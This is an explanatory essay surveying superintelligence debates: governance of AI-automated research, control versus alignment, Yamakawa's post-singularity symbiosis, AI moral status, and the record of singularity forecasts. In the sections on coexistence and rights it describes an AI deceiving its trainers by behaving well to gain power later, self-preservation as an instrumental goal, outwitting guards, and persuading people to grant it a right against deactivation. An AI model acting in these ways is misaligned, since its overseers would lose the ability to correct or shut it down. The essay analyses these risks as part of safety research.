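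To address these dangers, they propose that governments consider requiring companies to report standard figures on how much research AI does and how fast models improve. Independent evaluators could test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, much as resident inspectors do in American nuclear power stations. Governments could require safety measures before development continues, or limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period. Governments should also prepare ways to pause particular work in data centres, and emergency plans for mass unemployment, international conflict or loss of control.

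Little of this is law so far. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that the EU AI Act and a White House memorandum both name AI that builds AI as a concern, but naming a risk does not require a company to report anything. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal AI research or don't specify what companies must measure. They cite California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The table compares their main proposals with the laws in those three places.

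| Proposal | Do these laws require it? |
|---|---|
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes, in all three, with different definitions |
| Regular figures on the automation of AI research | No, but California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Evaluators working inside companies | No, although the EU's voluntary code provides for outside testing of some models |
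| Limits on the pace of improvement | No |
| Government emergency plans for extreme AI progress | No |

The paper offers these measures as options, without drafting any as law. It warns that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. It also acknowledges that nobody has a precise way to tell when an intelligence explosion has begun, a serious gap in a plan that depends on activating measures at the right time. The uncertainty over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold shows the problem. If that threshold had been legal, the company could have disputed the measurement in court and might have replaced the model before a judge ruled.

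## How could humans and more capable AI live together?

Laws like those Chan and colleagues propose work only while people can enforce them. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on superintelligence and legal personality, points out that licences, liability and sanctions all depend on this. A superintelligence might foresee and block any attempt to limit it, or manipulate people into doing what it wanted. Most proposals for living with such a system take one of four approaches.

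| Proposal | What it assumes | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control | People can contain or switch off a system more capable than they are | The system could outwit the people guarding it |
| Give AI values compatible with human ones | Developers can instil the right values and check that they last | An AI could imitate those values without having them |
| Merge with AI through enhancement | People can improve as fast as machines and still be themselves | The result might replace humanity |
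| Negotiate coexistence with AI that people cannot control | The AI has a lasting reason to keep an agreement | People may have nothing it needs |

### Control and compatible values

The control problem is whether people could contain or switch off a superintelligence, and the alignment problem is whether its goals would stay consistent with human values. Solving either would make the other less urgent. People would have little reason to contain an AI whose goals they could trust, and an AI with bad goals could do little harm if it could not act on the world.

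Containment already fails sometimes, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in, which involved agents far less capable than a superintelligence would be. Developers would need much better security to contain much stronger systems, though one badly secured test does not show that containment is impossible.

Even perfect control of AI would leave open who gives the orders. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that the people in charge may give contradictory or malicious orders, but that an AI able to override bad orders would be in charge instead. It concludes that neither arrangement provides both control and safety. No government meets that standard either, but countries reduce the danger of bad orders by dividing power between several people and institutions, and they could try the same with AI.

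*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes preserving human control by not building AGI or superintelligence. Nobody would then have to outwit a more intelligent machine, but every country and company able to build one would have to choose not to.

Alignment would make control less necessary, but it is easy to give an AI slightly wrong goals. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose only goal is making paperclips destroys humanity without malice, because it uses every available resource to make more. Developers now correct a model's behaviour partly by having people judge its answers. In the Forethought paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that this will stop working once people can no longer recognise bad behaviour. A misaligned AI might also behave well during training to gain power later.

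Some writers think developers would get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes their view that once an unaligned one was running, nobody could regain control of it or change its goals. That is plausible for a system powerful enough to resist correction from the start. Developers who build a series of gradually stronger systems can learn from mistakes in the earlier ones, as long as those mistakes are visible.

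AI companies hope to use each generation of AI to help align the next. *Keep the Future Human* compares this to a fern that charms a six-year-old into looking after it. The child writes instructions for an older child, who does the same for a still older one, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each handover may seem to work, but it is hard to believe that General Motors will end up acting in the fern's interests. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the children already have goals of their own, whereas developers shape a model's goals by training it. Even so, if each handover had a 95 per cent chance of preserving the original goals, a series of ten would preserve them only about 60 per cent of the time.

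*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) proposes that people and superintelligence should adapt their values to each other. The AI would learn morality from human societies while discarding human bias and selfishness, and people would develop values suited to a shared society. The paper concedes that nothing guarantees harmony. Mutual adaptation also makes success harder to recognise, because if people and AI came to agree, the AI could have learned what people valued or persuaded them to value something else.

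### Merging with the machines

Enhancement would avoid a conflict between people and superintelligence by making people superintelligent. Chalmers preferred this outcome, and Vinge thought that amplifying human minds might be easier than building AI from scratch.

*On Controllability of AI* briefly objects that genetic enhancement or uploading would replace humanity with essentially a different species. How much this matters depends partly on which theory of personal identity one accepts, a question that divided Chalmers's commentators. Someone who thinks a person can survive gradual uploading may see the new species as the same people in another form, while someone who thinks an upload is a copy will believe that the original people have all died.

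Speed is a more practical difficulty. A company can release a better AI model within months, but researchers would need years to show that a brain implant was safe. AI might speed up that research, but then people would be relying on very capable AI before they had caught up with it. They would need control or alignment during that period, so enhancement looks more like a possible later stage than an alternative to either.

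### Yamakawa's post-singularity symbiosis

The fourth proposal applies if the others fail. In 2024 Yamakawa proposed a field called post-singularity symbiosis, which would study how people could survive and live well under a superintelligence they could not control as they wished. He called it an attempt to build "humanity's last bastion of survival".

He argues that superintelligence beyond human control is very likely to arrive, because it is becoming technically possible and would be hard to stop. Any superintelligence that lasts will probably try to preserve its own software and hardware, whatever its other goals, since it can achieve few of them if it stops existing. It may therefore put human welfare second. He thinks people should accept these conditions and preserve as many of their present values as they can.

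Yamakawa allows that superintelligence might take more than 100 years, that people might decide to halt its development, or that someone might find a way to control it. In those cases people might never use the field's results, but he defends the work as prudent preparation.

He divides the research into three areas. One of them, superintelligence analysis, would try to understand the motives, decisions and behaviour of superintelligent systems. Researchers could simulate many AI agents interacting and watch what values develop among them. They would also look for causes of instability, such as a shortage of resources or an excessive fear of risk. One proposed topic is how useful people would be to a superintelligence, and at what stage it would no longer need them.

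Superintelligence guidance would try to make the systems behave well towards people. Yamakawa hopes to encourage what he calls universal altruism, a concern for the welfare of all intelligent life. He also suggests using an AI modelled on the human brain as an interpreter between people and systems they cannot understand. Other ideas conflict with these, such as developing ways to attack a superintelligence or pretending to have hidden switches that could disable it. He warns that such threats could destroy trust. A bluff also seems unlikely to work for long, because a more intelligent opponent could read the paper proposing it.

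The human enhancement area covers education, culture, the purpose of life without traditional work, and social systems that do not depend on one central AI. Despite its name, it contains little about changing bodies or brains. Yamakawa's ten draft principles for human survival include protecting dignity and rights, respecting diversity and treating AI as a partner. They describe what people should want in such a world more clearly than how to get it from a superintelligence indifferent to humans.

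### A workshop in Philadelphia

The first workshop on post-singularity symbiosis took place on 3 March 2025 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In the call for papers, *PSS 2025*, Yamakawa argued that the field matters more when humanity's chance of survival is lower. Raising the chance from 1 per cent to 10, for example, would make survival ten times as likely. But raising it from 60 per cent to 69 would save as many lives on average. The value of the research depends on how many percentage points it could add, and the call contains no evidence about that.

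The speakers disagreed on basic points. Alon, Annunziata and colleagues, in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference*, describe an opening talk in which Yamakawa presented a "benevolent convergence hypothesis" that AI systems will eventually behave peacefully. This is more hopeful than his earlier premise, though he still thought people needed strategies in case it was wrong. Yampolskiy, a keynote speaker, argued that superintelligence would be inherently opaque, unpredictable and difficult to control. If he is right about all three, researchers may learn little from superintelligence analysis.

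Other speakers had more specific ideas. Koichi Takahashi, from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, considered the factors that would let one AI gain a decisive advantage over all others, including self-improvement and energy efficiency. Mark Miller, of the software company Agoric, favoured decentralised systems over central control. He also proposed a "universal basic capital" for a time when human skills no longer have economic value. Evan Miyazono, who runs the non-profit Atlas Computing, thought formal safety rules would work better than attempts to instil values, and wanted to automate checks that an AI obeys those rules. His proposal is more about controlling AI than coexisting with it.

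The workshop accepted twelve papers, on topics from AI rights to brain-machine interfaces, and gave its best-paper award to a proposal for supporting an AI's development through experience. A follow-up in Singapore in January 2026 brought together researchers who specify and verify ethical rules and others who study how ethics might emerge among increasingly autonomous AI systems (Yamakawa, Slavkovik and Rzepka, 2026). These events have given the idea a small research community but have not yet produced evidence that any of its methods would work on a superintelligence.

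### Does symbiosis concede too much?

Yamakawa published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* in June 2025, calling for people and AIs to flourish together. Yamakawa writes in *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* that some people hesitated to sign it. One reader of the manifesto objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving alignment or control, because otherwise the system would sooner or later do something catastrophic. Another replied that the manifesto implies more work on both problems and does not require equality. The second reader is right that coexistence need not be equal, but the manifesto's announcement does describe a future in which humans and AIs live "on equal terms".

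The objection is serious because guiding a superintelligence towards altruism would already solve much of the alignment problem. Without that ability, people would depend on the AI having some other reason to spare them. Symbiosis therefore seems most useful in an intermediate case, where the AI cares about people a little or needs something from them. The second reader made a similar point about partly aligned systems.

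*The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes Yamakawa's plan for a "mutual benefit treaty" between humans and AIs, along with an "immune system" in which AIs monitor and restrain rogue AIs. When someone asked what humans could give in return, he answered that AIs could use as a model the robustness that biological societies have developed over long periods. But a superintelligence could study that model once and keep the knowledge, and the stronger party has no reason to keep honouring a treaty once it stops benefiting.

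*Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes a talk in which the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that future beings will differ greatly in power and that people should aim for healthy unequal relationships, like the one between parent and child. But most parents love their children, so the comparison assumes the good will that alignment is meant to produce. At the same workshop, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone could compete with "locusts", agents that use all available resources to copy themselves as fast as possible. Even a benevolent superintelligence might have to devote fewer resources to people to keep up with such rivals.

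Researchers can prepare for control of AI to fail while still trying to prevent that failure. Such preparation becomes harmful if it persuades governments that nobody can prevent uncontrollable AI, or if it takes money from attempts to prevent it. Anthropic's postponement of a training run shows that companies can at least delay. Symbiosis research is much easier to defend as a small addition to control and alignment than as a replacement for them.

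### Keio's nearer aim

Keio University's human-AI symbiosis centre uses "symbiosis" quite differently. Its stated goal is a space in which the physical and digital worlds merge with a "human in the loop", meaning that people remain part of the system's operation, whereas in Yamakawa's scenario they have already lost that position. The centre's work is supposed to run from basic research to practical use.

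Keio's centre also starts from individuals. It regards society as the sum of what people do, and worries that too much attention to society obscures the individuals in it. Its researchers can use existing robots and software to test how people and machines cooperate, whereas Yamakawa's programme has to simulate what it studies. But a good result about a person working with a robot may be very weak evidence about a machine that no longer needs people.

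The university's June 2026 entry extends the centre's operation to March 2030, so it outlasted its original term. The two efforts are at least loosely linked, since the Philadelphia workshop was co-chaired by a Satoshi Kurihara, presumably the head of the Keio centre.

### Moral status and rights

All four proposals can leave out the interests of the AI. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*, a technical report by Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024), includes the well-being of AI among the field's aims. This aim makes sense only if an AI can fare well or badly. A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake, as a dog's do. Legal personhood is a separate matter, since a company has it without feeling anything.

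The strongest reason to take the possibility of machine suffering seriously is functionalism, which Chalmers defends. If he is right, a machine with the right pattern of causes and effects could suffer. Developers can also run many copies of a program, so a mistake about whether one system suffers could affect millions. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* gives a practical reason, arguing that the way people interact with AI now will shape how a future superintelligence treats them. It might, but people cannot assume that a superintelligence would return kindness as humans tend to.

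On the other side, theorists who tie consciousness to biology deny that any computer could be conscious, and no agreed test could prove them wrong. A language model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence either way, because it learned from text in which people describe their feelings, and its developers can train it to claim or deny having any.

Giving AIs rights could also be dangerous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a worry that very persuasive AIs could win a right not to be "killed" or deactivated, which would remove a safeguard that humans rely on to control them. And if every copy of a program had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could win an election.

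These dangers are reasons not to grant AI systems particular rights, but they are not reasons to deny them moral status. People can forbid cruelty to animals without giving animals the vote. Developers could likewise avoid training that might cause suffering, and keep the files of any system they switch off so that they could run it again. These precautions would be much less of a burden than a right to stay switched on, and would make sense even if the chance of machine consciousness were small.

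### Forethought's grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a solution to alignment would leave many of the other problems unsolved. They reject the common view that people will either lose everything to misaligned AI or use aligned AI to fix everything else. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, they expect ten kinds of "grand challenge":

- takeover by AI
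- highly destructive technologies, such as new bioweapons and swarms of tiny drones
- concentration of power in a few hands
- value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes very hard to change
- AI agents and digital minds, including the rights of digital beings
- the governance of space and its resources
- new competitive pressures
- disruption of the ways people find out what is true
- sharing and using a new abundance
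- challenges that nobody has thought of

To show why speed matters, they imagine the changes of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The danger is that events would speed up while people still thought, slept and held meetings at the usual pace, as if they had lived through the past hundred years awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

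Some of the problems could be left to aligned superintelligence, but others would arrive before it does or could only be solved before it exists. For example, a group that already controls superintelligence has little reason to share power, so people would have to agree on limits before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools that improve collective decisions, and starting to design institutions for digital rights and claims to resources in space.

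*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its case for urgency on a forecast of how quickly research effort will grow. It reasons that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast, so research effort should surge once AI's contribution rivals the human one. Whether discoveries would surge too depends on the returns to research, which economists have tried to measure. The paper acknowledges that fields with slow or costly experiments would advance less quickly. Several of its proposals, such as preventing the concentration of power, would be worth considering even if progress sped up much less than it forecasts.

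### Do these warnings distract from present harms?

AI systems already cause harm by reproducing social prejudice, spreading false information and producing fake pornography. Critics complain that talk of superintelligence distracts from these problems. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* examines, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Legislators' time and funders' money are limited, so concern about a speculative danger could leave less of both for people whom AI is harming now.

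Some critics also suspect the motives behind the warnings. An article on The Wire Science asks why people who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to worry about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. It suggests that warning of a hypothetical danger demands less sacrifice from them than repairing the damage their products already do. (Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres extend this into a criticism of the ideology behind such warnings.)

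*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither visions of catastrophe nor the usual lists of immediate harms adequately describe what AI could do to poorer countries. It mentions the misinformation campaigns that Kenya experienced even before large language models. A debate that covers only superintelligence and biased software in rich countries could therefore overlook many of the people at risk.

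Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

Three of the four groups read five headlines with short introductions, each group on a different topic: existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that style differences would not affect the answers. They then compared how the groups rated AI's capability to cause various harms and benefits, the likelihood of these within ten years, and the size of their impact.

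The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risks. On a five-point scale, they raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such risks by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But participants in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The evidence on distraction itself was mixed. In the second study, headlines about existential risk lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment for the many hypotheses in the study. The third study found an increase of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is evidence against a drop as large as the second study's but does not rule out a small one.

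*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in taking the study as proof that the claim of distraction is simply untrue. The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about present harms, but they do not show what years of such coverage would do. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas an editor with one front page has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also collected data on petitions and support for AI policies, but their test of distraction in the article relies on the three kinds of rating, so it cannot show whether warnings about extinction have changed what governments fund or companies repair.

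The warnings may have too little influence on the public to distract it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, report that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. People worry more about jobs, relationships and mental health. This fits the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected, but it gives little reason to expect that fear of superintelligence will build support for regulation.

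Officials and funders have to choose between the two concerns on some measures but not others. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents can help with both biased software and uncontrolled agents, but grant money spent on studying superintelligence cannot also pay someone to find out why a hiring program rejects qualified applicants.

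## How have singularity forecasts fared?

How much money and legislation superintelligence deserves now depends partly on whether and when people expect it. Writers have been predicting dates for the singularity, or for the machines that would cause it, for more than a century, and enough of those dates have passed to check the predictions. Forecasts of the singularity itself have done badly, while forecasts of the advances leading up to it have a much more mixed record. Some sceptics have also made large mistakes.

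### Infinity on 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a paper entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve to them. If N is the number of people and t is the year, their formula is:

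N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator shrinks to zero and N grows without limit. The .87 corresponds to mid-November. According to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. The three researchers gave the date a margin of error of plus or minus five and a half years.

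They thought people differed from fruit flies in a bottle, which compete for food as their numbers rise. Because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population might find better ways to feed and protect itself, and each person's contribution to growth would rise with the size of the population. Growth would then be roughly proportional to the square of the population, which is the hyperbolic case. By their formula, each doubling takes about half the time left until doomsday.

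*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the same kind of curve from a simple equation. Let y be the population, τ the timescale of its growth without any feedback, and K the strength of the feedback:

dy/dt = (y/τ)(1 + Ky)

If the population starts at y₀, it reaches infinity after τ ln(1 + 1/(Ky₀)) years. With τ = 50 years and Ky₀ = 0.1, that takes 120 years. But this result approximates e^(Ky) as 1 + Ky, which is accurate only while Ky is small. Using e^(Ky) itself gives about 91 years. The two versions are almost identical at the start, so a curve can fit early data well and still give a critical date that is decades off.

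The 1960 formula gives a population of 2.8 billion for 1960, when 66.87 years were left (66.87^0.99 is 64.1), and 27 billion for 2020, when 6.87 years were left. The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
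| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

For three decades the actual population was slightly ahead of the formula. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby titled his 1987 contribution to the debate "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula did better than many professional projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The actual and predicted populations were so close by then that which one was larger depends on the month and the data.

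The formula's failure was visible earlier in the growth rate. The formula required growth of 2.1 per cent a year in 1980 and 3 per cent in 1994. Actual growth had peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and was about 1.5 per cent by 1994. This may be why *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence from the late 1970s. A demographer could have ruled out the formula's forecast for the years after 2002 without waiting for the data, because it required the world's population to grow by more than 4 per cent a year. Kenya's population grew about that fast around 1980, when it was one of the fastest-growing in the world.

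The formula failed because better technology stopped producing more people once richer families began to have fewer children. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes this as the cancellation of a singularity.

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to overpopulation. He did not expect an infinite population. The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and its conclusion called for roughly halving the birth rate. IBTimes UK puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level, so the three researchers were roughly right about the change needed to avoid their doomsday, but wrong to think it would take deliberate population control.

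The United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

The forecast date also depended on the quantity chosen. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) applies the same method to world economic output from the year 1 to 1973 and gets an "economic doomsday" on 23 July 2005. Both curves describe the past well, but they reach infinity 21 years apart, and both dates passed without either quantity becoming infinite.

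### Earlier dates

Henry Adams had forecast a similar climax half a century before. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that in 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams divided history into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, was the square root of the length of the one before. He dated the 300-year mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900. An electrical phase of about 17 years would follow, then a final phase of about four, and human thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025.

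No measure of progress approached infinity at either date. The method could not have worked anyway, because the square root of a length of time depends on the units. The square root of 400 years is 20 years, but 400 years is also 4,800 months, and the square root of that is 69 months, or less than six years. If Adams had counted in months, his later date would have been 2006.

The first AI researchers predicted dates for advances in machines rather than for turning points in history. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* recounts forecasts by Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize, and Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The table also includes Good's forecast and one by Alan Turing, who proposed testing whether a computer could pass for a person in conversation.

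| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a computer fools 30 per cent of judges | 2000 | Language models did so in the 2020s |
| Simon, 1957: a computer beats the world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue did so in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Not yet |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Not yet |
| Minsky, 1970: human-level AI in three to eight years | 1978 | Not yet |

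All five forecasts gave dates that were too early. The two narrow ones came true decades late, and the three broad ones have not yet come true. Good's error was the least serious, because he claimed only that the machine was more likely than not to be built by his date. Minsky later disputed the words attributed to him.

### Vinge's window

Vinge's 1993 paper gives two deadlines. In the opening summary, Vinge expected the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. In the body, he wrote more carefully that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He cited the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, and he named specific years so that his deadline would not move.

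In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) repeated his forecast window of 2005 to 2030 and called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. No singularity had occurred by 2005, as he expected, but that was a very easy prediction to get right. The 2023 deadline in the summary of his 1993 paper has passed without any system that his readers would generally accept as superhuman. The 2030 deadline is four years away.

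Vinge also named signs to look for. If he was wrong, the growth of hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. It did not, and by 2010 he could point out that computers were still following Moravec's projection. If he was right, machines would take over more and more highly skilled jobs, and radical ideas would spread faster, though he admitted that ideas might only seem to spread faster because he was losing his own imagination with age. Ordinary automation and faster communication could produce both of these signs without a coming singularity. The hardware forecast was the easiest to check and did best, but Vinge warned in the same paper that the software would probably take longer.

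### Kurzweil marks his own work

Kurzweil has published far more dated predictions than anyone else in this literature. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

Outside assessors were much less generous. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong split the same forecasts into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people answered his own appeal, and a second group came through a volunteering website. He later organised a similar exercise on the forecasts for 2019, whose results appear in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

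| Assessor | Forecasts for | True or nearly true | In between or undecided | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| First volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Much of the gap comes from how the assessors read the forecasts. Kurzweil had written that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and he marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as portable computers. He had also expected computer displays that project images directly onto the eye. Such displays existed in 2009, mainly for military and industrial use, and he pointed out that he had never said they would be common. Where a technology was only a few years away, he called the prediction essentially correct because the book made its predictions by decade. Each defence has some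 merit, but a reader in 1999 would have pictured ordinary people owning these things. Reading forecasts this generously after the event makes it very hard for them to fail.

The score also depends on how the assessor divides the text. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* cites an earlier count in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them (94 per cent) entirely or essentially correct. One of the volunteers gave an example from Armstrong's list, in which Kurzweil expected intelligent roads for long-distance travel and conventional local roads. The volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, although a forecast of only conventional roads would have been more accurate.

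The percentage of forecasts that came true therefore means little without some measure of their difficulty. The programmer Dan Luu, who has reviewed the records of several futurists, gives the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score, which Caplan earned largely by betting against other people's rash predictions and making very cautious ones of his own. Forecasters also seem to tend to grade themselves generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines marks 66 per cent of his own forecasts from the 1990s as correct and another 22 per cent as essentially correct, for a total close to Kurzweil's.

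Grout (2018), in *The Singularity Isn’t Simple! (However We Look at It)*, also considers developments that the forecaster missed altogether, which none of these percentages count. His example is *Star Trek*, which anticipated tablet computers and automatic doors but arguably not the internet. Kurzweil did well on this count, since in the 1980s he foresaw a worldwide network connecting people to one another and to human knowledge. He also expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997.

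Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". That seems fair for 2009, since specific claims made ten years ahead could easily have done worse than 42 per cent. The result for 2019 is much weaker, though different people assessed those forecasts. The volunteers unanimously rejected several forecasts about virtual reality, including one that a convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. Two others, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, arguably came true a year late, but because of a pandemic.

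Kurzweil regards his graphs of computing power per dollar as his most important forecasts, and they have been more accurate than his descriptions of daily life. He could not infer from a smooth curve for the price of computing what people would build with it or want to use. His dates for the singularity depend on the same kind of inference from hardware to its effects. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the singularity to occur around 2045.

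Kurzweil's 2029 forecast already looks good on a weak version of the Turing test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil's 2002 bet on the forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews. The 2045 forecast cannot be settled before that year unless a singularity arrives early.

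### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first systematic study of predicted dates for human-level AI. It used 257 predictions about AI, made from the 1950s onwards, that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 included a forecast of when AI of roughly human ability would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each forecast to a single median date, then compared the dates by who had made the forecasts and when.

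Expertise probably does little to improve predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. People develop good judgement when they see the results of their decisions quickly and often, as chess players do. Nobody who predicts the arrival of human-level AI gets that kind of practice, because it has not happened yet.

The data supported this. Experts contradicted one another widely, and their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and older predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction in both groups was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that people always predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no evidence for it.

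A distance of 15 to 25 years is suspiciously convenient, because it is near enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will remember the forecast. But the pattern does not prove that the later forecasts in the collection are wrong. The analysis treats a 1970 forecast that AI was 20 years away, which has failed, the same as one from 2010, which may still prove right. There is also a selection effect, since people who expect nothing for a century have less reason to publish a date. The study gives good grounds for ignoring a forecaster's credentials, but much weaker grounds for believing that AI is far away.

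*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases in detail. They come from sceptics as well as enthusiasts, and include Dreyfus's criticism of AI and Kurzweil's book.

### AI 2027 and the current surveys

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, takes over AI research during the following months and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The writers offered this as one plausible course of events, and most of them expected it to take longer.

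Early in 2026 the group graded what the scenario had described for 2025. Progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted speed, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If that pace continued, the programmers' milestone would slip from March 2027 to about March 2028, and superintelligence to about May 2029. The forecasters were again grading their own work, but they reported the shortfall less than a year after publication, and their predictions were specific enough for outsiders to repeat the exercise.

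Surveys draw on the judgement of many people instead of a single story. AI Impacts, a research group in California, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. Its late 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of forecasting other subjects. It published its latest AGI results in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus. The Metaculus dates below are as of 26 July 2026.

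| Source | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Machines could do every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats nine-tenths of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
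| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |

The dates are so far apart partly because the forecasts are about different events. On Metaculus, weakly general AI has to pass a conversation test, a language puzzle test and a school mathematics exam, and play an old video game. The general system must also assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is much more demanding than either, because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Its experts gave only an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed, so without that assumption, the date by which they would give it even odds is later than 2050.

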